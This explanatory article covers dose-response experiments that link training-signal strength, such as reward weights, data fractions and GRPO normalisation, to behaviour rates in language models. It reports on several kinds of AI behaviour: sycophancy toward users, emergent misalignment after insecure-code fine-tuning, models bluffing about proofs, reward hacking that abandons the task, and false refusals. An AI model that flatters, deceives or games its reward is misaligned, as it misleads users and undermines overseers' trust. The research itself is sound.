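# Dose-response experiments linking the strength of a training signal to how often a model shows a behaviour

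## Why researchers vary the strength of a training signal

In a dose-response experiment on a language model, researchers train several copies of one model, each with a different strength of one training signal, and measure how often each copy then shows some behaviour. The term comes from pharmacology, where the dose is the amount of a drug. Here the dose is the strength or amount of the training signal, and the response is the behaviour rate, the share of sampled outputs on a stated set of prompts that show the behaviour. Researchers use the design to test claims that a model does something because its training rewarded it or its training data demonstrated it.

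Chat models often flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, and the usual explanation for this sycophancy is that the reward in training favoured agreement. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. The training had included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but these may not have been the only cause, because the same update also changed the handling of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified the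 shift.

Inspecting the finished model would not have shown what the thumbs signal did. That takes a comparison with a model trained with less of the signal, which someone has to train. The behaviour may also have been there beforehand. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 openly released models from five families, including versions that had not yet had any chat training. Every one of those early versions already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted it further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of being wrong. So some or all of a chat model's deference to its user may come from an earlier stage of training rather than from the reward.

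Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish why a model gave a particular output from why it developed the behaviour at all. Dose-response experiments address the second question.

### How training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts paired with good replies, written by people or other models, and adjust its parameters to make those replies more probable. The collection of examples is called the data mixture, and developers choose how many coding problems, medical questions and polite refusals it contains.

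In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, a reward function scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reduces this procedure to a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. The base model matters because an update can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, so identical rewards can have very different effects on models that initially behave differently. The paper's experiments raise or lower the starting probability of a target behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

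For some tasks a program can compute the reward, for example by running a piece of code against tests. No program can check whether a reply was helpful, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons. People see two replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each reply a number $r$ such that the difference predicts the choice:

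$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. If the raters like replies that agree with the user, the scores will inherit that taste. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, checked for it directly. They took questions in which the user voices a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts the agreeing replies had the higher average score. A reward that favours agreement is therefore a real ingredient of training. Whether it made any particular model sycophantic is a further question. (Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one straight from the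 comparison data.)

A model that chases a score without limit tends to end up with strange text that happens to score well. The standard precaution is a KL penalty, which makes the training objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved: it is the average, over replies drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$, and it is zero only if the two distributions coincide. With a large $\beta$, every bit of movement costs more reward. A larger KL penalty therefore normally means a weaker push away from the starting model, although in a short run the model may never move far enough for the penalty to matter much. Notation varies here,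 and it can trip up a reader who compares papers. Shapira and colleagues write the penalty with $\beta^{-1}$ in front, so that a larger $\beta$ in their formulas means a stronger push. Some recipes have no penalty at all: *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains models on creative word association, removes the term entirely.

A run is one complete training of one copy of a model from a stated starting point. Every run involves chance, both in the order of the examples and in the replies the model samples, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models, and the gap between them shows how much difference chance alone can make. During a run, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and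 Scale* (2025) covers three architectures, with six seeds each and 73 checkpoints per run, for a total of 1,314 saved models. Few experiments on large chat models have nearly that many.

### Four doses

A dose-response experiment needs several arms, each made up of all the runs at one dose. One arm should be a zero-dose control, which gets the same training for the same length of time but without the signal under study. Most published experiments vary one of four things.

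Rewards often have several parts, and experimenters can strengthen one part by increasing the number it is multiplied by, called the reward weight. In OpenAI's case, the obvious experiment would have been to retrain the model with the thumbs signal at, say, zero, a quarter, half and all of its actual weight, but the company's account doesn't report one. Experimenters can also use a weight to discourage a behaviour. For prompts in which the user is wrong, Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward $r(x,y)-\lambda A(x,y)$, where $A$ is 1 if the reply endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise. Raising $\lambda$ should reduce sycophancy.

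The mixture fraction is the share of training examples that carry the signal, and experimenters raise it by replacing ordinary examples with ones that do. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, calling each share a dose.

Experimenters can vary the number of training steps (parameter updates) by continuing a run and measuring the behaviour at successive checkpoints. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) did this for an assistant trained by reinforcement learning against a 52-billion-parameter preference model (also called a reward model). Two kinds of sycophancy increased over the run: praising a text more when the user likes it, and shifting towards an answer the user suggests. Repeating a user's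 mistake showed no clear trend.

The strength of the KL penalty runs backwards as a dose: the experimenter lowers $\beta$ to let the reward push harder.

Changing the reward weight or the mixture fraction changes one specific signal relative to the rest of the training, whereas using more steps or a smaller $\beta$ strengthens everything that the training favours. If sycophancy rises with the number of steps, something in the training raises it, but the suspected signal is only one candidate.

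### Association, effect and explanation

Someone who blames a reward for a behaviour may be claiming any of three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim about a training signal and a behaviour is that they occur together. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give a clear example. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose training data and intermediate stages are public, switched in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after the DPO stage that followed. But the DPO stage introduced a new objective, new data and many additional updates at the same time. In Tülu-3-8B, another open model with a DPO stage, the rate fell slightly between the same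 two stages. Yao and colleagues, who also compared stages, say they cannot tell from their study which part of a training recipe produces which property.

A stronger claim is that raising the signal raises the behaviour rate. To support it, researchers have to change the signal's strength and measure the result. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 1,119 multiple-choice questions, each with an annotation that marked the correct option with probability $p$. Models trained with a higher $p$ followed the annotation more often. The full curve comes from one seed, with two more seeds at $p$ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, so there is some check on chance variation near the top of the range and less at lower values.

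The OLMo study also has what looks like a dose-response curve. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students, each on preference pairs in which one teacher model had written all the preferred replies and another all the rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). But teachers differ in size and general ability as well as in sycophancy, even when they come from the same model family, as these did. Reversing the labels on one fixed set of replies is a cleaner intervention. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% when the larger teacher's replies were preferred and 0.6% when the labels were swapped. This is good evidence that the contrast between these two teachers drives the behaviour, but it doesn't show which aspect of the contrast is responsible, because the swap reverses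 every difference between them.

The strongest claim is that the model shows the behaviour because this signal favoured it. For that to be true, the signal must have been present in that model's actual training, at a strength that mattered, and must have worked by favouring the behaviour. The last condition can fail even when the causal effect is well established. Blank and colleagues had another model score all the preference pairs for agreement with the user. The preferred replies agreed in 5.93% of cases and the rejected ones in 6.41%. When exactly one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply only 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore appeared to favour correcting the user, yet students trained on more of this data became more sycophantic. Anyone who had seen only the rising curve would probably have concluded that the data rewarded agreement, although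 nothing visible in the data supports that.

### Mill's method of concomitant variations

The reasoning behind the design is much older than machine learning. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described a way of finding causes that he called the method of concomitant variations. He argued that if one phenomenon varies whenever another varies in some particular way, it is a cause or an effect of the other, or the two share some causal connection. Mill found the method useful for causes that nobody can remove entirely. For example, an experimenter cannot remove all the heat from a body but can make the body warmer or cooler and watch what follows.

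Developers can adjust the strength of a training signal even when they cannot eliminate it. For example, they cannot remove everything that favours agreement from a preference dataset, because agreeing with a user who is right is usually the correct reply. In the OLMo data, when only one reply endorsed a *true* premise, that reply was preferred 87.3% of the time.

Mill's conclusion leaves open reversed causation and a common cause. An experimenter who sets the dose can rule out both. The model's behaviour after training cannot have influenced a dose fixed beforehand, and a common cause cannot explain the pattern if nothing else changes with the dose. Epidemiologists often cannot set the dose, so they have had to argue more cautiously from the same kind of pattern, which Austin Bradford Hill called the "biological gradient" in 1965.

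### Neighbouring designs

An on/off ablation removes an ingredient and compares the result with the full recipe. This is Mill's method of difference. It needs only two arms and is often enough, but the result can depend on which level counts as "on". One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from the control's when up to 75% of the training set was harmful, and changed only at 90%, so a two-arm experiment at 75% would have shown no effect. With reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily with the dose.

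Ablation also works poorly when a signal is spread thinly across the data. Blank and colleagues used an established attribution method to find the examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, and filtered out up to 60,000 of them, but sycophancy did not decrease. Taken alone, that result might have suggested that the data did not cause the behaviour.

Model size is not a training signal, so comparing models of different sizes is not a dose-response experiment, even though it also produces a curve with a number on the horizontal axis. A larger model may know more, fit its data more closely and respond differently to the same reward, so a behaviour that grows with size could have any of several causes in training. It is better to hold size fixed, or to check afterwards whether a result holds at other sizes. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their study on models of up to 72 billion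 parameters and found that the effect of a suggestion on the model's answer probabilities held at every size.

Researchers can also edit a trained model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They add a direction associated with some trait at different strengths and observe how the outputs change. Because this is an intervention whose strength can be varied, the resulting plot may look just like the ones in later sections. But it identifies the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour now. Two models could have acquired the same mechanisms from different training signals, and editing their activations would not show which signal was responsible in each.

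## The dose: the setting chosen and the signal the model receives

The nominal dose is the number an experimenter sets, such as a reward weight or a percentage of the training data. The delivered dose is how strongly training pushes the model's parameters towards the behaviour. The two can differ for any kind of signal. For example, 10% of a data mixture may mean a hundred examples or ten thousand. Reward weights need particular care because standard training software rescales rewards after the experimenter has set the weights. If the behaviour rate stays flat as the weight rises, the behaviour may not respond to the reward, or all the arms of the experiment may have received nearly the same delivered dose.

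In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, the signal the model receives closely follows the reward the experimenter sets. The algorithm works out the parameter change that would make a sampled answer more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward, so doubling the reward doubles the change. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses an update of this kind in a very small network and treats the size of the reward as part of the learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the parameters. Many language-model experiments instead use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the size of the reward matters much less.

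### Advantages in GRPO

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, often 4, 8 or 16, and scores them all. It then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of answers with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage.

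Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ doesn't change GRPO's normalised advantage, because $c$ cancels in $c(r_i-\bar r)/(cs)$, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also notes. An experiment comparing reward multipliers of 1, 10 and 100 would therefore give all three arms the same training signal. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because GRPO adds it after the normalisation.

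Experimenters usually change the weight of one reward component and leave the others alone. Some of that change reaches the model, but how much depends on what else varies within the group. Suppose an answer earns 1 for being correct and a bonus $w$ for flattering the user. The model samples four answers to an easy question, all correct, and two of them flatter. The rewards are $1+w$, $1+w$, 1 and 1, so each lies $w/2$ from the mean, and the standard deviation is also $w/2$. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1. The advantages are zero only when $w=0$, so the signal from this group depends on whether there is a bonus, but not on its size.

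Software details change this a little. Implementations usually add a small constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses 0.0001. With that constant, a bonus of 0.01 gives advantages of ±0.98, and the bonus would have to shrink to about 0.0001 before the advantages fell much (to ±0.33). Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $n-1$ instead of $n$, which gives ±0.87 for any bonus.

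Now suppose the question is harder, and the four answers cover every combination: correct and flattering, only correct, only flattering, neither. Correctness and flattery vary independently. The rewards are $1+w$, 1, $w$ and 0, with standard deviation $\tfrac12\sqrt{1+w^2}$. Each advantage is the sum of a part due to correctness, $\pm 1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$, and a part due to flattery:

$$\pm\frac{w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

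| Bonus $w$ | Flattery's part of the advantage | Correctness's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Raising the bonus weight from 0.1 to 1 multiplies flattery's part of the signal by seven, but raising it from 1 to 10 increases that part by only about 40%. Flattery's part cannot exceed 1, however large the bonus. A behaviour rate that levels off at high weights may simply reflect this limit.

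The last column is a problem for causal claims. At $w=10$ the model gets a strong push to flatter and hardly any push to be correct, so the high-dose arm differs from the low-dose arm in two ways. If the high-dose model answers differently, the weaker correctness signal may be the reason.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove more generally that, in the limit of large groups, the correlation between an independent reward component and the advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. This reduces to the formula above when there are two components with equal standard deviations and one is multiplied by $w$. But components rarely have equal standard deviations, so equal weights needn't deliver equal doses. Ichihara and colleagues trained a small model to translate English into Japanese with two equally weighted rewards, one for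 accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, and readability rose from 0.70 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A Llama model trained in the same way stopped writing Japanese altogether, and one of its English sentences earned a readability score of 0.99.

When components are correlated, the delivered dose can even have the wrong sign. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the total reward includes the covariances between its components. If flattery and correctness have equal spread and correlation $\rho$, the correlation between flattery and the advantage becomes

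$$\frac{w+\rho}{\sqrt{1+w^2+2w\rho}}$$

When flattering answers are more often wrong, so that $\rho=-0.5$, a bonus of $w=0.1$ gives a net push of −0.42. Training then reduces flattery even though the reward includes a bonus for it, and the net push becomes positive only when $w$ exceeds 0.5.

### How the dose drifts during a run

The delivered dose can change during a run, even when the bonus's weight stays fixed, as hard questions become easy for the model. A model that starts out getting half its answers right produces groups that mix right and wrong answers, in which a bonus of 0.1 contributes 0.10 to the advantage. Later it answers many of the same questions correctly every time, and in those groups the same bonus contributes ±1, ten times as much.

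The signal a model receives can also fade during training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers about videos and for using a required format. The format reward reached its maximum early in training, while accuracy rose slowly. Once every answer in a group earns the format reward, that reward no longer distinguishes between the answers and so stops providing a training signal.

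The signal also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), if a 0-or-1 reward is the only thing that varies and the model earns it with probability $p$, the total weight on the rewarded answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in GRPO and $p(1-p)$ without the division by $s$. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers therefore gets about a fifth of the weight it would get at 50%, or about one twenty-fifth without the division. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes the same effect for questions that a model nearly always or nearly never solves, which have almost no influence on training. With groups of eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no instance of a 1% behaviour, so a reward for it has no effect in those groups.

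### The optimiser

After the advantages come the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that each parameter should make. Most language-model training passes them through an optimiser called Adam or its variant AdamW. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

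where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Multiply the whole loss by 100, and $m$ grows by a factor of 100, $v$ by 10,000 and $\sqrt v$ by 100. The step stays the same.

Adam doesn't cancel the scale of the loss exactly. When gradients are very small, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator and the scale matters again. If the scale changes mid-run, the running averages take time to catch up. Many recipes also clip gradients, shrinking any whose overall length exceeds a limit (1.0 in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*), and scaling up the loss makes gradients exceed that limit more often. *SocialRL* (2026) observes that dividing all rewards by one common standard deviation amounts to changing the learning rate. That is true of a plain gradient step, but Adam mostly cancels this effect. To strengthen the entire training signal, an experimenter has to change the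 learning rate itself or the number of steps.

Changing the balance between the gradient's components still changes the update under Adam. If the gradient is $g_{\text{correct}}+w\,g_{\text{flatter}}$, a larger $w$ turns it towards flattery. Likewise, multiplying the reward but not the KL penalty strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, unless group normalisation has already removed the multiplier. But Adam keeps the step at roughly its usual size, which limits the delivered dose even in an algorithm without GRPO's division. If some parameters received gradients only from the flattery bonus, $w$ would cancel out completely for them.

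### Changing the normalisation

Researchers who want the weight to affect the signal more directly can drop the division by $s$. In the hard-question example, flattery then contributes $\pm w/2$ and correctness $\pm 1/2$ at every weight, so raising the bonus no longer weakens the correctness signal at this stage. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) leave out the division when testing when a model learns to bluff, and note that including it would shift the payoff at which bluffing takes over. However, training can fail without the division. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it.

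The alternative is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results. Ichihara and colleagues do this, and in their translation experiment readability rose to 0.76 while accuracy also improved, to 0.69. Their method makes the scale of each reward irrelevant, which creates a trap for dose-response work: a weight that multiplies a reward *before* its own normalisation has no effect whatsoever. Liu and colleagues apply the weight afterwards:

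$$A = A_{\text{correct}} + w\,A_{\text{flatter}}$$

When all four answers are correct, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is zero and the advantages are $\pm w$, so a bonus of 0.01 is a hundred times weaker than a bonus of 1. Liu and colleagues then normalise again across the batch of prompts. This keeps the overall scale steady and partly restores the ceiling, but preserves the differences between groups.

### What happened when researchers varied the weight

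The best published sweeps of reward strength use length rewards, because developers often want reasoning models to write less. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They tested four weights for the length reward. One version gave it for any short answer, and the other only for short answers that were correct. The table gives the share of answers over the limit, averaged across five mathematics benchmarks. That share was 54.2% before training.

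| Length reward pays for | Normalisation | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.75$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | Sum of rewards | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Any short answer | Each reward separately | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Short, correct answers | Sum of rewards | 20.2% | 17.1% | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Short, correct answers | Each reward separately | 13.8% | 12.3% | 12.1% | 4.9% |

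The top row is almost flat, and group normalisation can't fully explain why. If length and correctness varied independently and equally, these weights would deliver 0.24, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.71, nearly a threefold increase. Liu and colleagues attribute the flatness to the ease of the task, since a model can always write less and so earn the length reward at any of these weights. In a smaller model trained with equal weights, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 of the 500 steps. When they made the reward harder to earn, the same four weights produced a clear dose-response curve. The sweep has no zero-weight arm and gives one figure per weight with no spread across seeds, so the small differences within the flat rows may be chance.

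Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, included a zero-dose control. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct solutions shorter than any it had found before. The untrained model averaged 7,710 tokens per answer. Training with a length weight of zero reduced this to 5,674, and weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave 3,934, 4,085 and 3,937. Without the control, a reader would have credited the length reward with the entire drop, although about half of it occurred at a length weight of zero.

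Multiplying the weight by ten, from 0.1 to 1, changed the average answer length by three tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that GRPO's normalisation offset the weight. That fits the easy-question example, where any positive bonus has the full effect, but their results don't establish it. The model may have had little room left to shorten its answers. The results also look noisy, since the three weights gave 2,910, 4,057 and 2,978 tokens on one of the three benchmarks. Rerunning the sweep without the division, with several seeds per weight, would help separate these explanations.

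Other sweeps do show a graded response. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplied the task reward by a factor that penalises length, and found that answers gradually lengthened as the penalty strength fell from 1.0 to 0.1. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalised a model by 0, 0.5 or 1 for declining to answer answerable questions. False refusals fell with each increase in the penalty, but not linearly. So a reward setting can control a behaviour under group normalisation, but its numerical value is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

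The most confusing case is *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), in which answers grew too long whether the length weight was below or above the accuracy weight. The paper's explanation is that the accuracy reward produced a much stronger gradient even when its stated weight was smaller. If so, accuracy may have dominated the signal the model received in both cases, even though the order of the stated weights was reversed.

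A weight can also change how fast a behaviour takes over without changing the final result. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) combined a correctness reward with easier ones, such as a reward for brevity, and the models abandoned the task and gave bare guesses. Lowering the easier reward's weight delayed this collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. Normalising the rewards separately didn't prevent the collapse either. If a sweep stopped every run before the low-weight runs collapsed, it would show a clear dose-response curve, but longer runs would flatten that curve.

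### What to record

Experimenters can log quantities that track the delivered dose, which the configuration file doesn't give. At every step they should record how often the sampled answers show the behaviour, how often those answers earn the reward, how many groups contain both kinds of answer, and the mean advantage of the answers that show the behaviour. In the easy-question example this mean is 1 at any positive bonus, so logging it would reveal the problem. Multiplying the share of answers that show the behaviour by their mean advantage gives roughly the push on the behaviour's log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is here the behaviour rate. (Bottman and Oblomkov derive essentially this for a version of GRPO without the division.) The KL divergence at the end of training measures how far the model moved, including the effects of the optimiser and the clipping, but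 it covers every change in the model's outputs, not just the behaviour.

All of these logs are flawed as measures of dose because anything measured after training starts is partly an outcome of training. If several runs use the same weight and differ only in seed, the model in one run may happen to flatter more often early on. It then collects more flattery bonuses and probably ends up flattering more too. A plot of the final behaviour rate against the number of bonuses would slope upwards even though every run had the same nominal dose. Some rewards build this feedback in. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, each new shortest solution became the standard that later answers had to beat, so a model that shortened its answers quickly also faced a stricter reward.

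Bottman and Oblomkov show that feedback can change what a model learns even when the expected payoffs are identical at the start. Their model had to judge whether a statement followed from a set of rules. It could claim without proof that the statement followed, which always paid a fixed amount, or say that it didn't and supply a certificate. In one arm, a checker paid for valid certificates. In the other, a lottery paid the same sum with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At a payoff slightly too low to favour honesty, all four runs with the checker ended 68 to 85% honest after 160 steps, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. Under the checker, the model got better at writing certificates, which raised the pay for honesty, whereas the lottery didn't reward improvement.

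The nominal dose is still the right quantity for the causal comparison, because the experimenter fixed it in advance. Logged quantities help to explain the shape of the curve. An experimenter can also estimate the delivered dose before the first update by sampling groups of answers from the starting model, applying each candidate weight and computing the advantages. Bottman and Oblomkov measure their success rate in this way, on the model before reinforcement learning. Such an estimate depends only on the starting model and the settings, so training can't have influenced it, and it takes very little compute compared with a run. It would also have shown in advance whether weights of 0.1 and 1 were different doses, at least at the beginning of training.

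## The response: measuring how often a behaviour appears

A measured behaviour rate depends on the prompts, the sampling settings, the rule or judge that labels the outputs, and the runs that the experimenter averages over. Any of these can distort a dose-response curve. Keeping them the same in every arm helps, but a prompt or judge may still work differently on a high-dose model than on a low-dose one.

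### Prompts: two curves from the same models

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts behaving badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Mixing harmless examples into the training data had seemed to prevent this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested that remedy by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, with at least three training runs per share. They then sampled 100 answers from each model to each of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world.

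They asked the questions once with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and once with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Without the system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the system prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when 20% of the data was insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% when 90% was. Averaged over the eight questions, the rate with the system prompt never fell as the fraction of insecure code increased.

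Someone who used only the ordinary prompts would have concluded that insecure code has almost no effect until it makes up nearly the whole dataset. In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 20% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to features of the training data, and that the harmless examples mainly suppress the general one. Other coding cues also raised the rate of misaligned answers, although a note that the user was a Python programmer raised it less than code templates did. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1. It also appeared when bad security advice replaced the insecure code and a request to explain things to a complete beginner replaced the coding prompt.

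The cue can be a topic instead of formatting. In a related experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

The average over eight questions also hides differences between the curves for individual questions. On a question that offers to grant the model a single wish, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code grew. Some questions had a peak at a middle fraction, and on others misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain fraction. With eight questions and two models, a peak could easily appear somewhere by chance, so Dubiński and colleagues trained six runs instead of three at fractions of 20%,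 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at peak and trough did not overlap. The monotone average curve therefore depends on this set of questions and their equal weighting, and a different set could have produced a reversal from the same models.

### Sampling settings

Dubiński and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so the model drew each token at random according to its own probabilities. At temperature 0, it would always take the most probable token. Suppose a prompt has only two possible one-word replies, and the dose raises the probability of the bad one steadily from 40% to 60%. The behaviour rate climbs with that probability at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it stays at zero until the probability passes 50%, then jumps to 100%. Averaged over hundreds of prompts that cross 50% at different doses, the rate at temperature 0 would still look smooth, but with eight prompts it would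 rise in visible steps.

### Judges

Most experiments use another language model to label outputs, and this judge makes mistakes. Let $\theta$ be the true behaviour rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of innocent outputs it passes). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate the judge will report:

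$$p_{\text{judge}} = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_0+q_1-1$$

If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same in every arm and $J$ is positive, the judge's errors compress the curve but don't change its direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as an illustration. With those rates, a true rise from 0% to 100% would appear as a rise from 30% to 90%.

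Judge errors that change with the dose are more dangerous than constant ones. Suppose the true rate is 10% in every arm and the judge always catches 90% of real cases, but models write more oddly at higher doses, so the judge wrongly flags 12% of answers without the behaviour at the highest dose, up from 2% at the lowest. The measured rate then climbs from 10.8% to 19.8%, although the true rate hasn't changed.

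Such differences do occur between models. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions, treating correct answers as the behaviour. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge model scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers ($J = 0.09$) and considerably better on Qwen's (0.38). Two arms of one experiment should be more alike than these models, which come from different developers. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges also lose accuracy on distorted text, which heavy training can produce.

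Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a standard correction, $(p_{\text{judge}}+q_0-1)/J$, and researchers can estimate the error rates by having people label some outputs. The labelled outputs have to come from every arm. When Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models, the correction made the comparison worse and put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed this wrong result that had seemed certain, but dividing by such a small $J$ left an interval too wide to be useful.

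Measuring a rare behaviour requires a judge that very rarely flags answers that don't show it. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the other answers, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and nearly all the flags will be errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives distort the estimate in proportion to $1/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the true rate. An insensitive judge misses real cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing on one test set, and no formula can recover a true rate from that result. So if the measured rate stays near zero at low doses, the judge may be missing the behaviour.

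### Answers that drop out

Heavily trained models sometimes produce incoherent text, so experimenters have to decide how to handle it. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. They excluded answers that consisted of substantial Python code, answers that scored 50 or less for coherence, and answers without a numerical alignment score, such as clear refusals. They counted the remaining answers as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30.

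These exclusions are sensible, since a block of code doesn't answer a question about gender roles, but they make the denominator depend on the dose. If an arm has 10 misaligned answers and 90 harmless ones, its rate is 10%. If a higher dose turns 40 of the harmless answers into code, they are excluded and the rate rises to 10 out of 60, or 17%, although the number of misaligned answers hasn't changed. Counting incoherent answers as harmless can instead create a false reversal. If a model misbehaves in half of its coherent answers but only 40% of its answers are coherent, its measured rate is 20%.

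The cut-off can also differ between prompts. Dubiński and colleagues raised the coherence cut-off from 50 to 99 for one coding cue, a template for a web application, so the rates for that cue come from a more selected group of answers than the rates for the other prompts. Experimenters can show such effects by reporting the share of answers excluded in each arm and the rate with and without them.

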